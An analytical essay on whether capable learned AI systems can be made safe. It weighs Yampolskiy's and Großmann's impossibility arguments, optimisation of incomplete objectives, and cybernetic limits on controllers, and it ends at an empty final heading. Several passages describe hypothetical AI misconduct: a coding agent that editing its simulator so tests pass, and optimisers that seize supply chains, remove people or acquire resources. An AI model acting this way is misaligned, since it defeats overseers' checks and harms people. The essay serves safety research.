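# Can advanced learned AI systems be made safe? The impossibility argument, degrees of freedom and the comparison with aviation

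## The claim, and what "safe" and "impossible" mean

Most of today's advanced AI systems are learned systems, such as the language models behind chatbots. Their behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules. Most researchers in AI safety, the field that works on keeping such systems from doing harm, assume that the problem can be solved, even if it is hard. But some hold that no method can make a highly capable learned system safe, where capability means the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out this claim at length in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). One of his reasons is that a more capable system has more ways to act, and so more ways to fail.

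The obvious reply is that people have made other complicated, dangerous machines safe, especially aircraft. Whether this reply works depends on what aircraft engineers know about their machines, whether anyone could know the same about a learned system, and what "safe" and "impossible" mean. People on both sides use these two words in several senses, sometimes within one paper.

### Trained, not designed

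Engineers who build a sensor for a spacecraft know exactly what it has to do: deliver a measurement every so many milliseconds, with no more than a stated amount of noise and drift, as long as conditions such as temperature and vibration stay within stated limits. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by a physicist who worked alongside such engineers, describes how they meet these requirements. They model how the tolerances of each component affect the performance of the whole device, then compare the models with tests that yield many measurements, so that a mismatch exposes whatever the models left out.

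A neural network, the usual kind of learned system, has no such model behind it. It turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, and they start out random. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the data and the measure of error, but not what any single weight is for. They could not easily do so, because an ordinary program needs explicit rules, and people turn to machine learning when they cannot list them, as Yao (2025) points out in *The Alignment Trap*.

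A developer can print every weight in a network, but it is hard to work out what the weights do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, give some idea of how hard. They looked for the texts on which switching off a given weight changed a network's predictions, had a language model write a short description of when the weight mattered, and checked the description against new text. In sparse networks, where most weights are zero, 12 to 31% of weights had a single short description that passed this check. The share was lower in ordinary dense networks. Even a complete list of such descriptions would not show how the weights act together.

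*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that most other ways of looking inside a network require running it and recording its internal activity. Such a recording is evidence about the inputs tried. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, calls the behaviour of general-purpose models "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

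One working program is enough to show that a system can write one, but safety researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, even by people who are trying. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the main differences between safety research and the rest of AI research.

### Safe by which standard?

A safety property is a precise statement of what a system must never do, or may do only with a stated small probability. A guarantee is a proof that the property holds under stated assumptions. People who argue about whether AI can be safe tend to have one of three standards in mind.

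The strictest meaning of "safe" is that the system never fails. Yao defines a system as perfectly safe when H(π(x)) = 0 for every input x, where π is the rule by which the system turns an input into an output and H measures the harm in that output. A system that gives one harmful output to one strange input fails this standard. Yampolskiy applies the standard to superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. He thinks people can make AI safer but never "100% safe", and that anything less is not enough when extinction is possible.

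Engineers normally work to a different standard, a maximum failure rate. The failure rate is the share of actions, tasks or hours in which a system does something it must not do. The maximum usually depends on severity, the harm that one failure does. Yao borrows a rule for this from risk analysis, F · N^α ≤ k, where F is the tolerated frequency of an accident, N is the number of people it kills, and α (at least 1) and k are constants. With α = 1, a society that tolerates an accident with ten deaths once in 100 years will tolerate one with 1,000 deaths only once in 10,000 years. Yao then argues that as capability grows without bound, so does the possible damage, and the tolerated error tends to zero.

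Even so, the second standard remains distinct from the first, because the tolerated rate is above zero at any given level of capability. Since the number of people is finite, the formula never reduces that rate to zero unless one counts extinction as infinitely bad. Yao's result also concerns what a society would demand, and does not establish what engineers could deliver.

The third, comparative standard is that the system should do less harm than would occur without it. Yampolskiy mentions a version of this, a machine as safe as an average person doing the same task, and rejects it because he expects the public to forgive machines less than people. Comparisons should also account for exposure, meaning how often and in how many settings a system is used. An automated adviser that has half the error rate of a human one but gives ten times as much advice makes five times as many errors. Whether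 that is worse depends on what the additional people it advises would have done without advice.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes a related choice in its scale of how hard alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, might be. One could require a technique that keeps working however intelligent the system becomes, or only one that works on systems just capable enough to reduce the danger from other AI systems, for instance by doing safety research. A proof that the first kind of technique is impossible would not necessarily rule out the second.

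### Four things "impossible" can mean

Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, who distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible". It can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky admits that all his own uses were of the second kind. Yampolskiy wants a mathematical proof, but there are at least four different claims he could try to prove.

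- No safe system exists at the level of capability in question. (Some such restriction is necessary, since a program that does nothing is perfectly safe.) One safe and capable system would refute this, even if nobody could tell that it was safe.
- Safe systems exist, but nobody can recognise one. One capable system with a sound proof of safety would refute this.
- People can recognise safe systems, but only at a cost nobody can pay, such as a computation longer than the age of the universe. A cheaper method would refute this.
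- Safe systems are feasible, but nobody will build one in time. No theorem could settle that. It is a forecast about research, money and competition.

An example shows how different these are. Suppose somebody has written a judge, a program that looks at an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that takes a whole system and decides whether it has a safety property, in this case that the judge would accept everything the system could ever produce. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) shows that no verifier can be right about every possible program. The 2024 version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also takes any network that always finishes its calculation and puts the judge at its exit. If the judge accepts the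 network's output, the combined system returns it. If not, the system returns a stock reply that the judge does accept. Such a system passes on every input, whatever the network inside it has learned, so its safety, by this judge, is clear from how it is built. There are infinitely many such systems, because there are infinitely many networks to build one around.

The same authors describe a case where checking every input is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. A network whose input has L bits can receive 2^L different inputs. A forty-character message at eight bits per character has 320 bits, which makes about 2 × 10^96 possible inputs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

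Melo and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write the filter's judge. It is easy to write one that checks whether a chess move is legal, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether advice will hurt anyone. The stock replies may also make the system less useful. The example shows that the lack of a universal verifier does not rule out a safe system, though pessimists may still be right on other grounds.

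### From Yampolskiy to Großmann

Yampolskiy's 2020 paper concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program is controllable and safe in every sense. He describes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder first. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that a workout would be good for them. He argues that each step towards safety gives the machine more of the decision, so people can't have both full protection and full control.

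His proof that explicit control is impossible rests on a paradox. A machine ordered to disobey disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying. This shows that no machine can carry out every order. It doesn't show that the machine must cause harm, because it could respond to a contradictory order by asking for clarification, which hurts nobody. Most of his case is a collection of limits from control theory, computer science and other fields, and here he mixes different senses of "impossible". He concludes that no safe design for superintelligence exists. He also argues that nobody could prove a system safe even if someone could build a safe one, and that safe designs, if any exist, would be a tiny minority of the possible ones. These last two claims are weaker, and evidence for them is not evidence that no safe design exists.

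A journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), kept the conclusion. Yao's paper went further and called safe machine learning a logical contradiction. It argued that teaching a rule requires a comprehensive set of examples, and that producing this set requires already knowing the rule in full, which nobody did to begin with. But learned systems generalise from incomplete examples. Networks learn to recognise cats well, though not perfectly, without anyone first listing every possible photograph of a cat, so the argument at most rules out perfect systems.

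*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, published in PNAS Nexus in April 2026, offers a proof that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in ways that are undecidable and therefore unpredictable. But a system can be unpredictable without being unsafe. For example, we know a strong chess program's next move will be legal, even though few people can predict it.

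Safety researchers increasingly accept part of the claim. Dung and Mai (2025) report in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that these researchers concede that no single technique guarantees safety, and combine several in the hope that they will not all fail together.

The most careful recent statement of the impossibility argument is *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), by Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. The first of his three claims is that alignment is ill-defined. Human values differ between people, conflict with each other and change over time, and the widespread use of AI may also change them. He thinks judging by results does not help. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, people would reasonably have called that aligned with what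 its users wanted. If transformers later caused severe harm, judging by results would mean relabelling the same act as misaligned.

His second claim is that even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it across open-ended conditions of use. Computational limits restrict what can be checked, monitors miss things, and training optimises a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want. His third claim is that getting each system to meet its target would not be enough, because well-behaved systems can produce bad results together or through their effects on institutions. He would put more effort into watching what AI does after release, holding those who deploy it accountable, and making institutions able to absorb failures.

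Großmann's title is stronger than his text. He says that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, for example when an agent may take only approved actions. He also accepts that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, and replies only that rare failures can add up when use is very wide. By unsolvability he therefore mostly means that there is no general guarantee, which is much easier to defend than the claim that safe systems cannot exist. Yampolskiy now recommends building narrow tools for specific problems, according to The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, a 2026 interview. Both men therefore agree that some learned systems can be made safe enough to use. The remaining dispute is about how capable and how widely used such systems can be.

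### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy also makes an argument that doesn't depend on an impossibility proof. He writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. Nobody has done this for the control of superintelligence, he argues, so the burden of proof lies on those who say it can be controlled. SciTechDaily reported that he repeated this demand for proof in a 2024 book. *The Control Problem*, an online essay, proposes spending a few million on finding out whether any version of general AI could stay safe before spending hundreds of millions more on trying to build a safe one.

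This is wrong as a description of how engineering works. People flew before anyone had a general proof that controlled flight could be made safe, and researchers often spend decades on problems without knowing whether a solution exists. The lack of a solution so far is also weak evidence that the problem is impossible to solve. Yampolskiy himself quotes Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who argues that early failures are little evidence of a problem's difficulty unless they produce proofs of impossibility.

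But most of that engineering could survive its first failures. Early aircraft crashed and people died, but others went on to build better ones. Some AI researchers expect no second chance with AI. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". A natural objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers will meet many small failures first. The essay on high-reliability engineering responds with the old worry that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb at a tenth of the yield, then at two tenths, does not establish what the full-yield bomb will do. The main question is whether AI has a similar threshold that small failures give no warning of, and neither side can answer it from the history of engineering.

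If it is, developers have to give evidence in advance that their own system is safe. A proof that the control problem is solvable would not be enough, because the existence of some safe superintelligence would not show that the one in the laboratory is safe. The same essay mentions a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which had to work the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere, and did. Its engineers relied on a detailed understanding of their own device and many tests that agreed with it, not on a theorem about the feasibility of solar probes. It is fair to ask the same of AI developers, though according to the essay they are nowhere near it for general AI. So the burden-of-proof argument can support not building such a system yet, but not the claim that it can never be built.

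### The degrees-of-freedom argument

The remaining argument is meant to show that AI systems must become less safe as they become more capable. Yampolskiy argues that a narrow system has a finite set of choices, so in theory somebody could find and counteract every bad one. But a general system has infinitely many choices, and infinitely many potential problems remain however many safety patches its developers apply.

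The usual name for what grows here is degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a system's behaviour can vary. The phrase invites confusion, since it can refer to a network's internal parameters, to the actions available to it, or to the outcomes that nothing constrains. The argument is about available actions. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Each added capability adds to the actions available to the system.
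2. Some of the added actions are harmful.
3. The means of excluding harmful actions grow more slowly than the actions do.
4. So the risk of harm rises without limit as capability grows.

The last line needs explaining before anyone can test it. The first three are about the number of actions, but risk also depends on how likely the system is to take them and how much damage they do. A probability cannot exceed one, so "without limit" has to mean either that a serious failure becomes practically certain over the period of use, or that the expected harm keeps growing because each failure does more damage.

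## Why more capability can mean more ways to fail

Whether the argument's first two premises are true depends on what one counts as a degree of freedom. The term comes from mechanics, where there is little doubt about what to count.

A door on a hinge has one degree of freedom, because a single angle gives its position. An arm with seven hinged joints has seven. To place the arm's hand, an engineer has to fix six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. That leaves one degree of freedom, so the elbow can swing while the hand stays still, as a person's can with the palm flat on a table. The spare joint lets the arm reach around obstacles, but if the engineer specifies only where the hand goes, the elbow could swing into something nearby, such as a glass, and knock it over.

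### Parameters, actions and outcomes

The number of parameters in a learned system is a poor guide to its behaviour. Swapping two units in the middle of a network, along with all their connections, moves many weights but changes none of the outputs. Larger networks tend to be more capable, but a network with a billion weights can still do only two things if its only outputs are "on" and "off".

The available actions are what the system can do at each step, such as writing a word, running a program or sending a payment, and they correspond to the arm's joints. The unconstrained outcomes are features of the world that the system can affect but that are not part of its objective, like the position of the elbow. The number of parameters, actions or unconstrained outcomes can grow without the other two growing. Connecting a language model to a bank account adds actions but no parameters, and deleting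 a line from its objective leaves another outcome unconstrained without adding an action.

### How fast the actions multiply

A system that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps can produce 10^20 different sequences. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years. Adding an eleventh action raises the number to 11^20, about 6.7 times as many. About 85% of those sequences use the new action at least once.

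So the first premise holds, and the growth is fast, when a new capability means a new action. But much of what people call capability adds no actions. A chess program that improves from beginner to champion still has the same legal moves. A language model writes with a fixed vocabulary, so a weak model could in principle write any text that a strong one of the same design could, if only by luck. These improvements expand the set of outcomes that the system can bring about reliably, so the premise is better stated in terms of those outcomes.

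The second premise is hard to deny, because useful and harmful acts often take the same skill. Anyone who can repair a database can also wipe it. But not every added action makes a system more dangerous. Brakes, for example, make cars safer even though they give the driver one more possible action at every moment.

### What an optimiser does to whatever its objective omits

The unconstrained outcomes are a better reason for worry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, explains why in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. He compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In the passage as quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's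 description of AI risk* (2017), he adds that a capable enough system will prefer to acquire resources, because they help it to complete its task.

Limited resources cause the extremes. Suppose somebody has 12 units to split among three goods, and the true value of a split is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. A system receives an objective that counts only the first two goods, and it starts from a split with too little of both.

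| Split of the 12 units | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 8 (start) | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

At first the system improves things, because the first two goods really were scarce. The true value is highest at an even split. A weak optimiser that stops at 5, 5, 2 overshoots slightly but still leaves things better than they were at the start. A strong one continues from there until only 0.01 of the third good remains, which adds 0.36 to its score but lowers the true value by 4.9. Each further halving of the third good would lower the true value by another 0.69 and add almost nothing to the score, but a system that maximises only the score would still do it.

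Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and want more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. The system's objective includes only some of these attributes. They first show that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the system could trade a little of it for more of an attribute in its objective, so the optimisation would not have settled.

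That alone need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which it is not. The first is that, for any level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Then, for any level of value, however low, complete optimisation ends up below it, whichever attributes are mentioned and whatever optimisation method is used.

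The second condition matters a great deal. If a law kept the third good in the table from falling below 1, the strong optimiser would end at 5.5, 5.5, 1. The true value would be 3.41, slightly worse than at the start but not catastrophic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they leave out the last two because they are hard to measure. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can go below zero, the best arrangement is 5 of each, worth 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement leads to about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, worth 14.1, which is a serious but limited loss. The theorem predicts unlimited harm only where the omitted thing can become extremely bad,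 as human health and survival can.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective while the system is running. At the start of the table, an extra unit of either of the first two goods is worth about four times as much as an extra unit of the third, so an objective that names only those two works well. It stops working well at 4, 4, 4, and somebody then has to change it or switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the objective can work if the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. They also show that a system that left all unmentioned attributes alone would be safe in their model, but concede that this is hard to build when there are many attributes and some are unknown.

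Russell wrote only "often", but the problem he described can arise even when the target is modest. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a system that makes widgets. If its task is to make as many as possible, it does better by taking over the world than by building an efficient factory. If its task is to make 15, it can still have a reason to do more than build the factory. Suppose its score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number it makes. Its expected score is then minus the variance of v, minus the squared distance between the average of v and 15. A factory that averages exactly 15, with a standard deviation of 2, has an expected score of −4. The system can still raise this score by making production more regular, for instance by building spare capacity, seizing its supply chain and removing people who might interfere.

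The algebra is right, but only four points are left to gain, so an objective that subtracted more than four points for seizing a supply chain would remove the incentive to seize one. The original difficulty then returns, because someone has to think of supply chains, and of everything else, in advance.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to calculate how much a designer would have to specify. They consider a system that fully optimises an objective fixed beforehand and based only on outcomes. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A designer can forbid this once somebody has thought of it, but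 there are too many possible failures to list.

The theorem puts a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes needed as fallbacks. The designer needs fallbacks because they do not know which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome had a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer would have to supply about a million. For the coding agent, where an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the bound would be millions or billions of terabytes.

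That number depends on the strong assumption that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. Learning that one blackout is bad would then teach a system nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same value. They argue that the bound stays huge, assuming that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a capable system could almost always attain some outcome in the group where the grid runs much as it does now, and by their formula one such group is enough to make the number of fallbacks small. Their paper therefore supports Russell's warning better than it supports the estimate in terabytes.

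They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer can give, optimising some objective to some limited degree improves on the starting point. In the table, true value likewise rises at first and then falls.

It is less clear how far this applies to the systems people use. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and release a system with frozen weights, which does not explicitly optimise anything. They leave open whether it still behaves as if it did. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the usual reasons to expect such behaviour before she criticises the case built on them. Two of these reasons are that systems that pursue goals are economically valuable and that training may produce them even when nobody intends it.

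### A more reliable system can do more harm

As with the automated adviser, wider use can outweigh a lower failure rate, and greater severity adds to the effect. Over a given period,

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × severity.

Suppose an AI assistant carries out a million tasks a year and fails at one in 1,000, and each failure costs $100. It does $100,000 of damage a year. Its successor fails at one task in 2,000. Because it is better, people use it for ten times as many tasks and trust it with more important ones, so each failure costs $200. It fails 5,000 times a year and does $1 million of damage, ten times as much as before. To keep the damage at $100,000, its developers would have had to cut the failure rate to one in 20,000, a twentieth of the original rate.

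The expected damage per task is ten cents for both assistants, because the successor fails less often but does proportionally more damage when it fails. The whole increase in total damage comes from wider use, which presumably brings ten times the benefit too. The argument's conclusion could therefore come true without any single task becoming riskier. Someone worried about total damage will think the successor much worse, even though its harm may be no greater relative to its benefit.

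Average severity can also be misleading. If one failure in a million is catastrophic, it may account for most of the expected harm while barely affecting the failure rate, so it is better to calculate expected harm separately for each kind of failure.

### Capability, generality and control

So far, "capability" has covered both how hard a system's tasks are and how varied they are. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) separate the two and add a third quantity, control. They plot a system's chance of success against the difficulty of the task. Capability is the area under this curve, and generality is how steeply the curve falls. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while another's success rate declines steadily from 100% at difficulty 0 to zero at difficulty 10. Both curves have an area of 5, so the systems are equally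 capable, but the first is more general because it has no gaps among the easier tasks.

They use "control" to mean how reliably the system itself behaves, not how much power people have to direct it. They measure it by how little the states the system passes through vary, specifically as the maximum possible entropy of those states minus their expected entropy.

They expect risk to rise with capability and generality in most cases. Very incompetent systems are also dangerous because they fail at their duties, though people at least know what to look out for. As a system improves, people find it harder to list the situations it will get into and the side effects it will have. Once it is better than people at a task, they can't fully predict what it will do, because if they could, they would be just as good at it. A more general system has more tasks for which somebody has to show that it is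 safe. Generality also makes a system easier to rely on, since a user can count on it to handle anything easy.

More control should lower risk, they argue, as long as the system's goals are acceptable. They illustrate this with an agent that must cross a grid to reach a goal without falling into a pit. An agent with more control strays less from its successful path, so it has fewer chances to fall. They don't test this with an experiment, and the argument has a gap. Their measure of control covers only the grids where the agent is likely to succeed, while their measure of risk covers all of them. An agent could therefore become steadier on grids it already solves and no safer on the others. Still, the example shows how a system could become both more capable and safer if its reliability also improved. Measurements of recent models are needed to tell whether this happens in practice.

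### Do large numbers make failure likely?

Some versions of the argument infer the likelihood of failure directly from the number of possibilities. Yao, for example, calculates what share of a system's possible rules are safe. A system that receives m yes-or-no inputs can face 2^m situations. If it gives a yes-or-no answer in each, it could follow any of 2^(2^m) rules. Yao supposes that only one rule is perfectly safe, such as always answering no. That rule is then one of 256 when m is 3, and one of more than 10^308 when m is 10.

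The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that only one rule is safe. If a wrong answer did harm in only one of the situations, half of all the rules would be safe, however large m was. Yao also drew 50,000 simple rules at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Someone who could recognise a safe rule would need about 270 random draws to find one, without any training.

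Training changes a network a little at a time, from what it already does towards what scores better, rather than drawing one at random. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares calculations that assume a random draw to the creationist argument that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. Evolution modifies proteins that already work instead of assembling them from scratch, and the proteins with which people see red and green are about 96% alike. Gyges also cites a paper by Iris van Rooij and coauthors, which argued that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, partly because a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Nearly all of those are nonsense that no sensible program would produce. Go has about 10^170 positions, as Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed*, and learned systems play it superbly after seeing only a tiny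 fraction of them.

The same point applies to the earlier count of actions. Suppose the eleventh action is harmful. It appears in 85% of the possible sequences. But if training has left the system with a one-in-a-million chance of taking that action at each step, the system will take it in about one run in 50,000.

Yao argues that if safe systems form a thin enough set among all possible systems, a typical course of training will never reach it. But his proof takes as an axiom that training generically avoids thin sets, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

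The number of possible systems does not show that a trained one is likely to be dangerous, but training does not necessarily favour safe ones either. Training favours whatever scores well, and a system that does what people want may score the same as one that only appears to. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites experiments in which networks learned simple patterns before complicated ones. If human feedback is nearly right, the simplest rule that fits it might be the intended one, and the network would then ignore some of the errors in the feedback. According to the same paper, flawed feedback also rewards outputs that merely seem good. A preference for simple rules therefore helps only if the intended rule is simpler than one that produces such outputs.

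Some researchers are trying to work out when training favours safety. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers a system that only makes predictions, and whose training takes no account of their effects on the world. Any link between scoring well and being dangerous would then be accidental. The paper argues that, under these and other stated conditions, dangerous predictors are improbable and the same training produces both accuracy and safety. This contradicts the idea that capability always brings danger, but the argument covers only one component of an AI system, and applies only if developers can meet the conditions.

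Gyges thinks a counting argument is the core of MIRI's case, and MIRI's writers have stressed how vast the space of possible minds is. Whether or not this is fair to MIRI, Gyges's objection to the counting argument does not apply to Russell's observation. The strong optimiser leaves almost nothing of the third good because its choice is not random, whereas a random split of the 12 units would seldom have that result. Gyges accepts that incautious developers could end in disaster, but objects to the claim that they are bound to.

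### Rules, rigidity and understanding

A single rule can exclude a huge number of sequences. "Never take the eleventh action" removes all 5.7 × 10^20 sequences that the eleventh action added. Rules can also block harmful combinations of actions. Suppose one of the original ten actions is to read a confidential file and another is to send a message outside the company. A program that blocks every outside message after the system reads the file needs to store only one fact, yet it excludes about 61% of the 10^20 sequences. The number of bad sequences is therefore a poor measure of how hard they are to prevent.

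Such rules work when software can recognise the harmful act. There is no similar rule against bad advice, or against a message that hints at the file's contents without quoting it. The rule in the example also blocks harmless messages. The argument's third premise raises the separate question of whether the controller needs as many options as the system it controls.

Another objection comes from mechanics. An arm whose joints all swing freely cannot lift anything. To lift a cup, its motors have to hold most of the joints stiff and move the rest together, so skill consists largely of restricting movement. Marklund and colleagues describe a humanoid robot run by an untrained network. Its movements are close to random, and they expect it to fall over and lie there. Training a robot to walk removes nearly all the movements it would otherwise make. In this sense, a capable system has fewer likely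 behaviours than an incapable one, even if both could take the same actions.

But the constraints that make a system skilled don't necessarily make it safe. An arm that can hold a heavy load steady can also hold it over someone's head. The robot on the floor is harmless because it can't do anything, and Marklund and colleagues attribute catastrophe to a system's competence for the same reason.

A more capable system should also be better at understanding what people mean. Russell told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, that a well-designed robot would have explained to Midas that he wanted only a few chosen objects turned to gold. His lecture slides say that better AI leads to worse outcomes when machines pursue fixed objectives, and to better outcomes under the design he proposes. In that design, the machine aims to satisfy human preferences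 but starts out uncertain what they are, and it treats what people say and do as evidence. It therefore has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off, since they may know something it does not. Russell reports proofs of some of these results, under assumptions about what the machine believes at the start, and says that much of the research remains to be done.

This objection holds for many ordinary mistakes. A system that understands what "clear the table" means is less likely to throw away the plates. But a system that understands a wish will act on it only if training rewards doing so. If developers train it on a fixed proxy for what they want, a better understanding of people may also help it learn what its graders will miss.

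## Whether a controller needs as many options as the thing it controls

The third premise of the degrees-of-freedom argument is that harmful actions multiply faster than the means of excluding them. A single rule can exclude an enormous number of actions, so defenders of the premise must explain why rules, monitors and human supervisors would still not keep up. Their explanations usually draw on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and on later theorems about what a controller must have.

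### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, stated the law of requisite variety in his 1956 textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He described control as a game in which one player picks a disturbance and the other, the regulator, sees it and picks a response. A table gives the outcome for each pair. "Variety" means the number of different disturbances, responses or outcomes. Ashby assumed that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the response is the same. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

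A regulator with 4 responses to 16 disturbances can't reduce the number of outcomes below 4. It must use at least one response against 4 or more disturbances, and Ashby assumes that the same response to different disturbances produces different outcomes. In bits (logarithms to base 2), 4 bits of disturbance minus 2 bits of response leave 2 bits of outcome. The regulator would need 16 responses to hold the outcome to a single value.

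If this carried over directly to AI, a supervisor would need new options whenever the system acquired new ones. People's options grow slowly, so the third premise would follow.

But the law concerns only the number of outcomes, not which of them do harm. Suppose a machine overheats by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 15, and breaks at 10. A cooler that can take off 0, 4, 8 or 12 degrees can always bring it down to 3 degrees too hot or less. A cooler that can take off only 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees can also limit the outcomes to four (0, 4, 8 and 12 degrees too hot), but the machine still breaks whenever it overheats by 13 degrees or more. Both coolers reach Ashby's minimum of four outcomes, but only the first keeps the machine safe, and it does so with four responses to 16 possible disturbances.

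### What a good regulator has to model

In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem that people usually quote by its title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They counted a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and they proved that the simplest good regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system. This is much weaker than the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence without understanding it completely, which the title can seem to imply.

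The regulator is a "model" only in the sense that its responses are a function of the system's states, and that function can assign the same response to many states. The better cooler, for example, sorts 16 temperatures into four groups. The theorem doesn't require a regulator to predict anything, and it doesn't apply to one that is merely good enough.

### What a bit of information buys

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much a controller can gain by observing a system. They measure uncertainty about the system's state by its entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin and 4 bits for 16 equally likely states. An open-loop controller acts without looking, like a sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller looks first, which is what engineers mean by feedback. The bound is

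ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in uncertainty with feedback, ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without it, and I(X;C) is the information the controller C gathers about the state X. Each bit gathered can therefore reduce uncertainty by at most one extra bit. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, their longer treatment, defines ΔH_open as the largest reduction from any starting distribution, because a measurement changes the controller's starting distribution.

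Their example is a system with two states, like a light switch that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. If it flips the switch without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be on or off. A controller that sees the switch can make sure it ends up off, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor were right only 90% of the time, it would gather 0.53 bits of information and remove the same amount of uncertainty. In a chaotic system, where small errors grow, the controller has to keep measuring. If errors double at each step, it needs at least one bit of information per step to stop the uncertainty from growing.

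This supports the pessimists better than Ashby's law does, because it limits what a supervisor can achieve with little information. A supervisor who receives only a yes-or-no report on each action an AI system takes learns at most one bit per action, however clever they are.

The bound covers only a single control action, according to *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), and repeated actions need a separate analysis. It also concerns uncertainty, not harm. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to convex cost functions, which can count large errors as worse than small ones.

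The open-loop term can be large. If the controller of the light switch had a third action, "turn it off whatever its position", it would need no information. Touchette and Lloyd point out that the controller in their example needs information only because its actions never merge two states into one.

### Fuses and locked doors

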